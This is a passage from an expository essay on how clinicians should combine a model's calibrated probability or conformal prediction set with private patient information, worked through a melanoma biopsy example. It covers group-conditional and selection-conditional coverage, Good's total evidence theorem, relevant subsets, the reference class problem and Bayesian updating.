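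Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof for features that vary continuously, so that no exact photo ever recurs. The proof works for any photo and any diagnosis, however absurd, such as a photo of an ordinary mole and the diagnosis "measles". A second population could be the same as the real one, except that one case in a billion consists of exactly this photo with this diagnosis. Everyone in it with exactly this photo would have measles, so a method that achieves 90% coverage for every photo in every population must list measles for this photo at least 90% of the time.

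A few thousand calibration cases will almost certainly not include the odd case, so calibration data from the two populations look the same. The method therefore has to list measles for this photo about 90% of the time in the real population too. The same argument works for any diagnosis, so the method is no more informative than software that ignores the photo, lists every diagnosis 90% of the time and lists nothing otherwise. This is true even if the real population is simple and well behaved, because the method has to be valid for all populations.

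The melanoma example is an exception to this result only because 1,000 patients share the same features. When features take a few values that recur often, a developer can count outcomes for each value.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker aim would be affordable, namely coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every group that the features define and that has a share of at least $\delta$. For continuous features and a numerical outcome, they proved that the average length of the intervals must be at least

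$$\inf_{0 \le c \le 1} \; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L_P(1 - c\alpha\delta),$$

where $L_P(1-t)$ is the shortest average length that achieves coverage of $1-t$ for someone who knows the true distribution $P$. At $c = 1$, the expression is simply $L_P(1-\alpha\delta)$, the length needed to raise overall coverage to $1-\alpha\delta$. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to a strange strategy that gives some patients an empty set and the rest an even longer interval. With normal errors, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the minimum is at $c = 1$. So no distribution-free method can produce intervals that are shorter on average than ideal 99.5% intervals, and the crude approach of raising coverage for everyone is about as good as any.

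The proof also explains why limiting the guarantee to groups defined by the model's features narrows the intervals so little. If no two patients have the same features, then in any finite list of patients, the features alone can define any subset, including the patients whose outcomes were most surprising. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a method that guarantees coverage for every feature group of share $\delta$ must therefore also guarantee it for every group of that size defined by features and outcomes together, and the intervals have to be wide to cover the most surprising outcomes.

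Statisticians have two partial solutions. They can assume that the relationship between features and outcomes is smooth, in which case coverage for each patient becomes approximately right as the data grow. Or they can limit the guarantee to a modest family of groups. For such a family, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold within each sufficiently large group a patient belongs to and use the most cautious one. The resulting intervals are nearly as short as possible if the family is simple compared with the number of calibration cases in its smallest groups. But software can apply this method only if someone has recorded which patients belong to which group.

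### Recording the fact

Suppose the hospital starts recording whether each patient's lesion has changed, both in the calibration data and for new patients. The developer can then group the calibration cases by this answer and compute a separate threshold for each group. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. Within each group, the past cases and the new case are still exchangeable, so the usual proof gives coverage of at least 90% in each.

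The calibration set has 1,000 patients in the same proportions as in the table, and the score is again 1 minus the model's probability, so harmless cases score 0.08 and melanomas score 0.92. Among the 124 patients with a changed lesion, the threshold is the 113th smallest score, which is 0.92, so new patients with a change get both answers. Among the 876 others, the threshold is the 790th smallest score, which is 0.08, so new patients without a change get only "harmless". Coverage is 100% in the changed group and 94.5% in the other. Only about one patient in eight now gets both answers. When the software had no information about the change, all patients got both, or 845 chosen at random did.

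The developer achieved this without retraining the model, which still assigns an 8% probability to everyone. But the doctor is no longer the only one with information about the change, because it has to be entered before the software can choose a threshold. In a real clinic, the guarantee would still be an average over all photos of patients with a changed lesion, not the coverage for this photo and this history together.

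Each group also needs enough calibration cases. With fewer than nine, the software must list every possible answer to meet a 90% guarantee, and for a 95% guarantee the minimum is 19. This is manageable with one yes-or-no question, but ten such questions divide patients into 1,024 groups, many of which will be nearly empty.

Zhong and colleagues found that separate thresholds can give lower coverage than a shared one when groups are small. They calibrated on about 73 patients at a time. When a group had too few cases, they used its largest score as the threshold, since a doctor can't use an infinitely wide interval. With $n$ cases, coverage is $n/(n+1)$, which is 50% for a single case. For people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, a shared threshold gave 86.7% coverage and separate thresholds gave 55.6%, against a 90% target.

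The paper reports that high-risk groups fell short of the coverage target in 57 of 68 combinations of patient cohort, attribute, model and target, and its abstract attributes all of these failures to the shared threshold. The detailed results don't support this, because at the 95% target the shared threshold was often adequate and separate thresholds failed. The 57 failures seem to be the cases in which at least one of the two standard methods fell short.

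Zhong and colleagues fixed most of the shortfalls by pooling calibration scores from repeated splits of the data and keeping each group's threshold at or above the shared one. Coverage for people with two copies of the variant rose to 91.1%, with intervals 1.6 times as wide as the shared ones. Intervals for the patients with the most severe dementia ratings had to be 2.1 times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

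How rare can a recorded fact be before this approach breaks down? Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, answer this for any variable $M$ that someone adds to the data. They developed the result for records with missing entries, where $M$ is the pattern of blanks. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of $1-\alpha$ for every value of $M$, whatever the distribution. If a value has probability $p$ and there are $n$ past cases, then every possible answer must appear in the set for that value with a probability of at least

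$$1 - \alpha - p\sqrt{n+1}.$$

With 1,000 past cases and a fact true of one patient in a thousand, a 90% guarantee forces the software to list each diagnosis, however implausible, at least 87% of the time. For the changed lesion, $p = 0.124$, so the expression is negative and sets no minimum, which is consistent with separate thresholds working there.

Zaffran and colleagues obtain useful prediction sets even for rare patterns of missing entries if they assume that the pattern is unrelated to the features and adds nothing about the outcome once the features are known. These assumptions may be reasonable when a clerk forgot an entry, but they don't suit a doctor's private information, which is worth having only if it does add something about the outcome. In simulations where the pattern carried such information, the method lost its coverage unless it could fill in the missing entries accurately.

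### When only some records contain the fact

A hospital may be able to ask patients in a research sample whether their lesions have changed, but not ask at every consultation. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) covers groups whose members the software can't identify when it makes a prediction. The method replaces membership with the probability of membership, given the features and each candidate answer. In the melanoma example, a patient with this photo has a 40% chance of a changed lesion if the diagnosis is melanoma (32 of 80), and a 10% chance if it is harmless (92 of 920).

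The method fits a threshold that depends on these probabilities, so a candidate answer typical of one group gets a threshold suited to that group. With enough data, coverage approaches the target in every group, even though groups may overlap and the software is never given anyone's group membership. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases and is larger for rare groups.

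Bairaktari and colleagues tested the method on predictions of personal income in 31 US states, without giving the software the person's state at prediction time. Average coverage within states was closer to the target than with the alternatives they tried. In a second test, on toxic online comments, the method came closest to the target when each group had more than about 500 calibration cases. With 250 per group, a simpler method that calibrated separately for toxic and non-toxic comments did better.

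Such a method can make coverage fair between groups, but it can't supply the missing fact. The model has the same data for all 1,000 patients, so the software can get exactly 90% coverage both with and without a change only by including each diagnosis at random for 90% of patients. The guarantee would then hold in both groups, but the sets would be useless.

A related option is to calibrate separately for each diagnosis, so that the set contains melanoma for at least 90% of patients who have melanoma, and likewise for every other condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this label-conditional coverage. It has an attractive consequence for private information. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the private fact is unrelated to the photo. Then

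$$\Pr(Y \in C(X) \mid W) = \sum_y \Pr(Y = y \mid W)\,\Pr\big(y \in C(X) \mid Y = y\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Coverage is at least 90% for every diagnosis, so overall coverage stays at least 90% when the fact changes how likely each diagnosis is. The developer doesn't need to know the fact. A parent's melanoma may come close to meeting the condition if inherited melanomas look much like others, but a recent change in the lesion probably doesn't, since lesions that grow quickly may look different.

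This guarantee is again an average over photos. If the set for this photo contains only "harmless", it misses every melanoma among patients with this photo, but the guarantee can still hold if the sets for other photos cover enough melanomas. Rare diagnoses are also a problem, because any diagnosis with fewer than nine calibration cases has to appear in every set.

### Consulting the model only when worried

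So far, the doctor has looked at a set for every patient. In practice, doctors often open a tool only when something bothers them, and what bothers them may be private information. When it is, the patients they consult the tool about form a group with different coverage, like the patients with a changed lesion in the table.

Suppose the doctor consults the model for three quarters of the patients with a changed lesion (93 patients) and for one in twelve of the others (73 patients). Of these 166 patients, 28 have melanoma, so the set "harmless" is right for 138, or 83.1%. The developer, who checks the sets against all 1,000 patients, correctly finds an error rate of 8%. The doctor, who counts only the consultations, correctly finds an error rate of about 17%.

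Whether coverage rises or falls depends on why people consult the model. If the doctor consulted it only to confirm that an unchanged lesion was harmless, coverage would rise to 94.5%.

*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) collects examples of this problem in which software or a fixed policy makes the selection. In drug discovery, for instance, researchers follow up only the compounds that look promising. In one real dataset, from earlier work by Jin and Emmanuel Candès, the sets had a nominal error rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the sets that contained only the answer "active" were wrong.

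Jin and Ren require coverage of $1-\alpha$ among the selected cases. They distinguish this from another popular standard, the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of selected cases that the sets miss, counted as zero when nothing is selected. For a single new patient, the false coverage rate equals the probability that the doctor consults the model and the set is wrong. In the example this is 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%, which looks excellent only because the doctor doesn't consult the model about most patients.

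Ordinary calibration fails for selected cases because they no longer resemble the full calibration set. The remedy is to calibrate only on past cases that would have been selected in the new case's place. For a selected new patient, Jin and Ren's method, called JOMI, does the following:

1. Swap the new patient with one of the calibration patients, so that the calibration patient is now the one awaiting a prediction.
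2. Apply the selection rule again to the rearranged data.
3. Keep the calibration patient if the rule selects that patient in the new patient's place.
4. Repeat this for every calibration patient, and compute the threshold from the scores of those kept.

If the selection rule uses known outcomes, the software has to repeat the procedure for each candidate diagnosis, because the new patient's true diagnosis is unknown. Given the selection, the patients kept are exchangeable with the new patient, so the usual rank argument applies and coverage among selected cases is at least $1-\alpha$.

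There is often a shortcut for choosing the calibration patients. Suppose a clinic gives its ten daily specialist appointments to the ten patients with the highest predicted risk. It can then calibrate on past patients whose predicted risk exceeds that of the highest-ranked patient who missed out. Jin and Ren also cover selection by the size of an initial prediction set. A hospital that acts without further review when the set contains only one answer could use this to control the error rate among those patients.

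All this depends on a selection rule that software can apply to past cases. The rule may be complicated, but it must not depend on the order of the calibration data, and it must use information that the data contain. Selecting the ten highest predicted risks meets these conditions, but selecting cases that worry a doctor usually doesn't. Even if the doctor always consulted the model when a lesion had changed, nobody could apply that rule to archived photos without a record of the change. Real doctors are less consistent, and they may never record the reasons for their worry.

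A hospital could still approximate the method without writing the rule down. For a few months, doctors could mark every patient for whom they would have consulted the model, and the developer could calibrate on those patients once their diagnoses were known. The guarantee would then apply to future consultations as long as doctors kept consulting the model about the same kinds of patient. But a doctor who finds the new sets more reliable may start to consult the model about easier cases. A more direct approach is to include the doctor's judgement as an input to the calibration.

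Even a perfect selection-conditional guarantee would give average coverage over consultations. In the example, it would apply to the 166 consultations as a whole, but the doctor would still know which 93 of those patients had a changed lesion.

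## Which probability a decision should rest on

For a patient whose lesion has changed, the remote doctor has two figures for the risk of melanoma: the model's 8%, and the 25.8% found among patients who reported a change. Both are correct, and the doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy. The argument for using 25.8% has four steps:

1. A decision should minimise expected loss, which is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.
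2. These probabilities should reflect all the evidence the decision-maker has.
3. The doctor's evidence includes both the model features $X$ and the patient's answer $W$.
4. The doctor should therefore use $\Pr(Y \mid X, W)$. The model's $\Pr(Y \mid X)$ is the right number only if the answer adds nothing about the diagnosis beyond what the features already show.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the rule in step 2 its name, the principle of total evidence. Most objections to the argument are objections to this principle.

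### What it costs to ignore the answer

Suppose a missed melanoma counts as a loss of 9 and a needless biopsy as a loss of 1, in whatever unit of harm the doctor and patient use, and correct decisions carry no loss. If the probability of melanoma is $p$, the expected loss is $9p$ without a biopsy and $1-p$ with one. The decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting, is therefore 10%.

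Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, derives the general rule for choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively. When treatment makes a disease less severe but doesn't affect whether the patient has it, the threshold is

$$\frac{\text{harm of treating a healthy patient}}{\text{harm of treating a healthy patient} + \text{benefit of treating an ill one}},$$

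which here is 1/(1 + 9). For the 1,000 patients, the total losses are:

| Patients | Loss with no biopsies | Loss with biopsies for all |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion changed (124) | 32 × 9 = 288 | 92 |
| No change (876) | 48 × 9 = 432 | 828 |
| All (1,000) | 720 | 920 |

A doctor who acts on the model's 8% orders no biopsies, misses all 80 melanomas and has a loss of 720. A doctor who uses the patients' answers orders 124 biopsies and has a loss of 92 + 432 = 524. The difference of 196 is the value of information, the reduction in expected loss from using a piece of information as well as possible.

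The prediction set leads to the same mistake as the probability. It contains only "harmless", so a doctor who orders a biopsy only when melanoma is in the set also loses 720.

Counting correct decisions would hide the improvement. Ordering no biopsies is the right choice for 920 patients, or 92%. Ordering 124 is right for 32 + 828 = 860 patients, or 86%, so accuracy falls even though harm to patients also falls. Hullman and colleagues reject accuracy in hindsight as a measure of decision quality partly because it treats all errors as equally bad. They add that a sensible decision can turn out badly by chance.

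### Why free evidence does not raise expected loss

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell (2024) retells his example in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor can consider the probability that a horse called Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding it, or given that fact and many others. The theory Ayer was criticising treats a probability as a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, so both figures are correct, just as 8% and 25.8% are. Ayer could find nothing in the theory to explain why the bettor should use the one based on more evidence.

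The statistician I. J. Good answered him in 1967. He proved that people who can get evidence for free and use it properly never expect to do worse than if they had decided without it.

The loss table illustrates the proof. A doctor who doesn't know the answers has to choose one column for everybody, and the lower total is 720, from "no biopsies". Knowing the answers lets the doctor choose a column for each row. The doctor could still choose "no biopsies" in both rows and get 720, so taking the smaller entry in each row can't give a higher total.

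In general, write $\ell(a, w)$ for the probability of answer $w$ multiplied by the expected loss from action $a$ among patients who give that answer. Then

$$\sum_w \min_a \ell(a, w) \;\le\; \min_a \sum_w \ell(a, w).$$

The left side is the expected loss for someone who knows the answer, and the right side is the expected loss for someone who doesn't. They are equal only if the same action is best whatever the answer is. The result holds on average, and some individuals do worse. In the example, 92 patients with harmless lesions have a biopsy that a less informed doctor would not have ordered.

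Good's proof is about whether to make an observation, but the doctor has already heard the patient's answer. Good replied that existing knowledge is like a record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation, worth making if it takes almost no effort.

Frank Ramsey and L. J. Savage had proved similar results before Good, and Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published two versions of the argument in 1931. A better-informed bettor does at least as well in fact if the probabilities equal real frequencies, but only expects to do so if they are the bettor's own degrees of belief. The saving of 196 is real because the table contains true rates, whereas a doctor who relies on personal judgement can only expect to do at least as well with more information.

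The theorem also has conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its unqualified conclusion "clearly false". Obtaining the evidence must have no drawbacks and must not affect the outcome. A long conversation with one patient fails the first condition if it delays help for another. The decision-maker must also update correctly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show that informative advice from a model can make decisions worse if the user treats it as independent of evidence that the user and model share.

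*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to people who update on uncertain evidence using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule. Suppose a patient's vague reply leaves the doctor 70% sure that the lesion has changed. By Jeffrey's rule, the risk of melanoma is 0.7 × 25.8% + 0.3 × 5.5%, or about 20%, which still justifies a biopsy.

### When the probability changes but the decision does not

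Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, states that additional information that changes patients' probabilities is useful only if it also changes the best care for some of them.

In Hosiasson's example, someone has drawn a card from an ordinary pack and laid it face down. The probability that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, or 23%. A closer look reveals a mark on the back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are face cards, so the probability falls to 20%. A person offered an even-money bet that the card is a face card should refuse in either case, so seeing the mark does not change the decision.

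For the melanoma patients, the patient's answer about whether the lesion has changed affects the decision only if a missed melanoma is between about 2.9 and 17.25 times as bad as a needless biopsy. If it were only twice as bad, the threshold for a biopsy would be 33%, and even patients with a changed lesion would fall below it. If it were 19 times as bad, the threshold would be 5%, and everyone would need a biopsy. Outside the range, the prediction set's coverage is still lower for patients with a changed lesion, but ignoring the change doesn't make the doctor's decision any worse.

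At the other extreme, private information may reveal the diagnosis. A doctor with a conclusive biopsy report for every patient would treat all 80 patients with melanoma and nobody else. The loss would be zero, so the reports would be worth 720, the most any private information could be worth for these patients. This maximum depends on how close the model's probability is to the threshold. With losses of 9 and 1, it is 900 per 1,000 patients when the model's probability is 10%, but only 90 when the probability is 1%.

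Statistical scores can understate how useful a fact is for a decision. Amin and colleagues point out that if the task is to state a number and the penalty is the squared error, the value of information equals the variance it removes. The patients' answers reduce the average squared error by only 6%, from 0.0736 to 0.0691, but they reduce the loss from biopsy decisions by 27% because they move 124 patients across the threshold.

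A fact that would not change a decision by itself can also change it when combined with another. Suppose again that missing a melanoma is twice as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so a biopsy is justified when the risk is above 33%. The risk is 25.8% for patients with a changed lesion and, say, 14% for those with a parent who had melanoma, so neither fact alone justifies a biopsy. But if 8 of the 20 patients with both have melanoma, their risk is 40%, which does. Amin and colleagues describe a similar case with a rare disease, where the doctor's evidence and the model's justify treatment only when combined.

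Private information may also change the losses without changing the probability. A patient may mention taking blood thinners, which make a biopsy riskier. If the harm of a needless biopsy rises from 1 to 2, the threshold for doing one rises from 10% to 18%. Even a model that gave the exact probability for this patient could not supply the losses.

### In what sense a true guarantee misleads

The developer's guarantee of 90% coverage is true, but it may not help with the case at hand. Statisticians have argued about such statements since the 1950s, usually when discussing confidence intervals.

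A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Casella, in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, explains that this figure describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data, and that it "need not apply in any way" to the data actually observed. In a simplified version of an example he takes from the statistician D. Basu, someone has to estimate an unknown number between 0 and 1 using only a random number generator unconnected with it. The answer is "between 0 and 1" 90% of the time, "below one half" 5% of the time, and "one half or more" 5% of the time. Whatever the unknown number is, exactly one of the two narrower answers is right, so the procedure is right 95% of the time. But a person who receives the answer "below one half" has learned nothing about the number, because the answer was chosen at random.

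Ronald Fisher wanted to exclude such cases. He held that a probability statement applies to a case only if the case belongs to no recognisable subset with a different probability. The patients with a changed lesion are such a subset for the doctor but not for the model. The original debate concerned subsets that a statistician could identify from the data used to compute the interval. With private information, whether Fisher's condition is met depends on who is trying to recognise the subset.

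Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, turned the idea into an objective test, and G. K. Robinson later made it more general. In Casella's account, a set of possible data $A$ is a relevant subset for a procedure with stated coverage $\gamma$ if, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ and every possible value of the unknown quantity $\theta$,

$$\gamma - \Pr_\theta\big(\theta \in C(X) \mid X \in A\big) \ge \varepsilon.$$

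The definition also has a version for subsets in which coverage is too high. Robinson expressed the test in terms of bets. If 92% is the right probability that a set contains the truth, a fair bet that the set misses the truth risks 8 to win 92. A person who makes this bet on all 1,000 sets breaks even, winning 80 × 92 = 7,360 and losing 920 × 8 = 7,360. A doctor who bets only when the lesion has changed wins 32 × 92 = 2,944 and loses 92 × 8 = 736. Anyone who offered the doctor these odds would lose 2,208, even though 92% is correct for the patients as a whole.

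Users with different evidence can therefore need different probabilities for the same output. The guarantee misleads a doctor who takes it as the odds for this patient, but not a hospital manager who wants to know how many sets will be wrong next year. The manager doesn't know the patients' answers, so 92% reflects all of the manager's evidence.

Not every recognisable subset is a reason for concern. Fisher's main argument for the relevance of such subsets rested on an intuition that Buehler and Feddersen proved false in 1963, according to Zabell's 1992 history of Fisher's ideas. As Casella describes it, they found in a special case that even Student's $t$ interval, the standard interval for the mean of a normal population, has a subset of samples in which its coverage is reliably above the stated level. Later work showed that this happens generally when the sample mean is small compared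 with the spread of the sample. The interval is too cautious in these samples, and Robinson proved that it has no relevant subset with coverage reliably below the stated level. Casella adds that a subset on which a procedure performs badly may not be a sensible basis for a conclusion.

For a doctor, the loss calculation is a more practical test than whether a subset exists. A subset matters if recognising it would change what the doctor does.

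### Which group the patient belongs to

The 25.8% is not the patient's "true" risk either. The 124 patients with a changed lesion differ in age, family history and other ways, and narrowing the group by each further fact would give another figure. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A case belongs to many groups, the event has a different frequency in each, and the data do not determine which frequency is the probability for that case.

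*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the reference class problem with a story about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so there are no data on others like him. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if he is treated as an attendee, 10% if he is treated as a scout and 33% if he is treated as a Canadian.

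The numbers in this example determine an answer, although the example is supposed to have none. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only 10 people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so he paid. This follows only from all three figures together. If 20 people had paid, the figures would not determine whether Alfred was one of them.

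Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability that is informative enough to guide action, not only the frequency interpretation. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this to the suggestion that probabilities for individuals make sense if they are degrees of belief. The believer still needs to know which objective facts should constrain the belief. Hájek proposes treating every probability as relative to some condition. This removes the question of which probability is the real one, but he accepts that a person still has to choose which one to act on.

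The principle of total evidence answers part of that question. Roth and Tolbert define the problem as a conflict between groups, neither of which contains the other. The 124 patients are part of the 1,000, so 8% and 25.8% don't conflict in this sense, and a doctor who knows both figures should use 25.8%, the one for the narrower group. There is a conflict if the doctor knows the model's 8% for this kind of photo and a published 15% for changed lesions in general, but nobody has counted patients who have both this kind of photo and a changed lesion. The two figures alone don't determine the risk for those patients, which could be above 15% or below 8%.

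The principle is also too strict if taken literally. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Suppes (1966) considers the probability that a man called Jones will live at least 15 more years. Suppes remarks that if Jones is an acquaintance, it may be impossible to list everything one knows about him. Good's theorem requires less because it applies to one fact at a time. A doctor doesn't need to list everything she knows about a patient to see that ignoring a changed lesion will lead to worse decisions on average.

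Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is easier to resolve when someone makes predictions about many people. Suppose two models often differ by more than a small margin. Among the cases in which one gives the higher probability, the actual frequency can't match both, so the data refute at least one of them, and correcting it makes it more accurate. Roth and Tolbert roughly calculate that about 34,000 cases would be enough to bring two reasonably good models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people. A doctor who wrote down a probability for every patient could take the place of one model. If the doctor kept giving 25% where the model gave 8%, the outcomes would show which was closer. Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that this can't settle what probability to give for a single patient.

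### Evidence that people may want to exclude

Some people argue that decision-makers should ignore certain facts even when they are informative and easy to obtain. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended removing race from the equation that estimates kidney function. Other critics of race adjustments in medicine argue that the adjustments may direct resources towards white patients.

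Manski replies that leaving out a predictive fact can't improve decisions about patients, and makes them worse whenever it changes which treatment looks best. He concludes that race-free risk assessment would harm patients of all races. This conclusion follows from the same mathematics as Good's theorem and, like the theorem, requires that the probabilities are accurate and that clinicians use them for each patient's benefit. Manski accepts that an algorithm may predict a poor substitute for the outcome that matters, and that some patients object to the use of race on principle. Good's theorem also assumes that using the information does no harm in itself, which is false if patients lose trust in a clinic that uses race and stop attending.

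Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, uses Good's proof to defend the principle and discusses its apparent conflict with political demands to disregard some evidence. In some cases there is no conflict, because the discrimination comes from using too little evidence. Roth and Tolbert retell an experience of the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of a Washington club where most attendants were Black. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. He was not wearing a uniform, and he pointed out that all the attendants were. She had relied on his race and ignored more informative evidence in plain view.

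### A tested figure against an informed guess

A real doctor rarely has a table of outcomes for patients with the same photo features and the same answer. The developer has checked the model's 8% against thousands of outcomes, while the doctor's figure for a changed lesion may be little more than an impression. Good's theorem doesn't show which figure is better, because it defines expected loss using the decision-maker's own probabilities. If those probabilities are badly wrong, the doctor will expect to gain from the extra information but may lose by using it.

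Manski (2018), in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*, describes the usual choice as one between an accurate prediction from fewer facts and a subjective prediction from more. He cites a long line of psychological research in which clinicians with additional information still failed to outperform statistical formulas. How much a doctor can lose depends on the kind of mistake:

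| What the doctor does | Biopsies | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Orders biopsies for changed lesions | 124 | 524 |
| Ignores the answers | 0 | 720 |
| Orders 124 biopsies for reasons unrelated to melanoma | 124 | 745 |
| Orders biopsies for everyone | 1,000 | 920 |
| Orders biopsies only for unchanged lesions | 876 | 1,116 |

The doctor's probability doesn't have to be accurate. A doctor who believes a changed lesion carries a 60% risk makes the same decisions as one who knows the risk is 25.8%, provided both put the risk for unchanged lesions below 10%. The relevance of the fact matters more. In this example, acting on an irrelevant fact adds only 25 to the loss, while acting on the relevant one reduces it by 196. But the added loss is small only because 8% is close to the 10% threshold. If the model had correctly reported 1%, the same 124 irrelevant biopsies would have added 112.

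Manski's own proposal avoids having to choose between the two predictions. Even without data on patients with both the photo and the fact, the overall rate limits what their risk can be:

$$\frac{\Pr(Y \mid X) - \Pr(\text{not } W \mid X)}{\Pr(W \mid X)} \;\le\; \Pr(Y \mid X, W) \;\le\; \frac{\Pr(Y \mid X)}{\Pr(W \mid X)},$$

where $Y$ stands for having melanoma, and the limits are cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the doctor knows that 12.4% of these patients report a change but has no data on what it implies. For patients with no change, the risk is at most 0.08/0.876, or 9.1%. This is below the threshold, so the doctor can rule out a biopsy without any judgement about what a change means.

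For patients whose lesion has changed, the limits are 0 and 64.5%, and the tested 8% isn't enough to decide on. Using it anyway means assuming that changed lesions are exactly as likely to be melanoma as unchanged ones. The doctor may have good reason to reject that assumption, even without a precise alternative. To decide here, the doctor only needs to believe that melanoma is at least 1.3 times as likely when the lesion has changed, since the risk is then above 10%. Manski suggests that software could ask clinicians for such limits and combine them with the tested figures.

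Manski considers rules that a doctor who can't narrow the range can use without choosing a single probability. One rule is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For a changed lesion, the worst-case expected loss is 9 × 0.645 = 5.8 without a biopsy and 1 with one, so this rule leads to a biopsy. Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is how much worse an action could turn out than the best alternative. This also leads to a biopsy.

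But a doctor using these rules still has to judge which facts are relevant. For a fact true of 1% of patients, the limits run from 0 to 100%, so a doctor who applied the rules to every rare fact would order biopsies even on the basis of irrelevant ones, such as a patient's dog having an unusual name. Almost every patient has some rare fact like this, so the result would be close to the 920 for giving everyone a biopsy.

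A doctor can therefore reasonably prefer the model's number when she has no good reason to think the additional fact matters or can't say whether it raises or lowers the risk, or when the fact points only weakly in one direction and the model's probability is far from the threshold. She should also be cautious about a fact that may already be in the model's data, such as an irregular border visible in the photo, because counting it again can cause the kind of harm that Amin and colleagues describe. If records show that her past departures from the model did more harm than good, then under the principle of total evidence she should take those records into account too.

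The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This is a sensible default, but reliability is a matter of degree, and statistics can come from sources other than the model's developer. The US National Cancer Institute's breast cancer tool, in the version Manski describes, counts a woman's close relatives with the disease but not her total number of close relatives. It also omits heavy drinking, which published research associates with higher risk. A clinician who adjusts the tool's figure for alcohol therefore has evidence for doing so, but may have to estimate the size of the adjustment.

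## Combining private information with a probability or with a prediction set

A clinician who corrects a tool's figure for a fact the tool omits has to decide how large the correction should be. If the figure is a calibrated probability, Bayes' rule gives the answer. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. With $Y$ for melanoma,

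$$\frac{\Pr(Y \mid X, W)}{\Pr(\text{not } Y \mid X, W)} = \frac{\Pr(Y \mid X)}{\Pr(\text{not } Y \mid X)} \times \frac{\Pr(W \mid Y, X)}{\Pr(W \mid \text{not } Y, X)}.$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

For the 1,000 patients in the melanoma example, the model's 8% means odds of 8 to 92. Of the 80 patients with melanoma, 32 (40%) report a recent change, as do 92 of the 920 others (10%), so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 32 to 92, or a probability of 25.8%. For patients who report no change, the ratio is 60% to 90%, or 2/3, and the risk falls to 5.5%.

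A doctor therefore doesn't need a table of outcomes for this photo and this answer. The model supplies the first factor, and the doctor only has to judge the second. At the 10% threshold, a biopsy is right whenever the ratio is above 1.28.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratio must be the one for patients with the same model features, which is why $X$ appears in the last factor. A ratio from a study of skin lesions in general may be far too large for a particular photo.

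Suppose another 1,000 patients send photos that show a ring of new pigment, a sign of recent growth. The model again estimates an 8% risk for each, and 80 of them have melanoma. Because the lesions have visibly grown, most patients report a change. They include 72 of the 80 with melanoma (90%) and 690 of the 920 without it (75%). The ratio of these rates is 1.2, and the risk for a patient who reports a change is 72 in 762, or 9.4%. This is below the threshold, so the doctor should not order a biopsy.

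A doctor who uses the general ratio of 4 calculates a 25.8% probability of melanoma and orders 762 biopsies. With a loss of 9 for each missed melanoma and 1 for each needless biopsy, the 690 needless biopsies and 8 missed melanomas give a total loss of 690 + 8 × 9 = 762. Ordering no biopsies would have given a loss of 720, so this doctor would have done better to ignore the patients' answers.

The mistake is to count the growth twice. If 2% of all patients who send photos have melanoma, a photo that raises the probability to 8% has multiplied the odds by 4.3, partly because it shows growth. The general ratio is right for this photo only if, among patients with the same diagnosis, reports of a change are unrelated to what the photo shows. If they are related, the correct ratio can be smaller, as it is here, or larger. For example, a report of growth is more alarming than usual if harmless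 lesions that look like this one hardly ever grow.

Combining several private facts requires the same care. If a changed lesion has a ratio of 4 and a bleeding lesion has a ratio of 3, a lesion with both features has a ratio of 12 (4 × 3) only if bleeding is no more common in changed lesions than in unchanged ones with the same diagnosis.

Knowing that two probabilities are calibrated doesn't tell a user how much the evidence behind them overlaps. If 2% of patients have melanoma, a model and a doctor might each arrive at a calibrated 8% for the same patient. If both rely on the same evidence, the risk is still 8%, but if their evidence is independent among patients with the same diagnosis, the risk is 27%. The threshold for a biopsy is above 8% and well below 27%, so the decision depends on the overlap. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) proves that a decision-maker who knows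 only that several forecasts are calibrated, and who prepares for the worst case consistent with that, can't in general match one who knows the true probability given all the forecasts. In experiments, people often neglect overlap in evidence.

### What a prediction set leaves out

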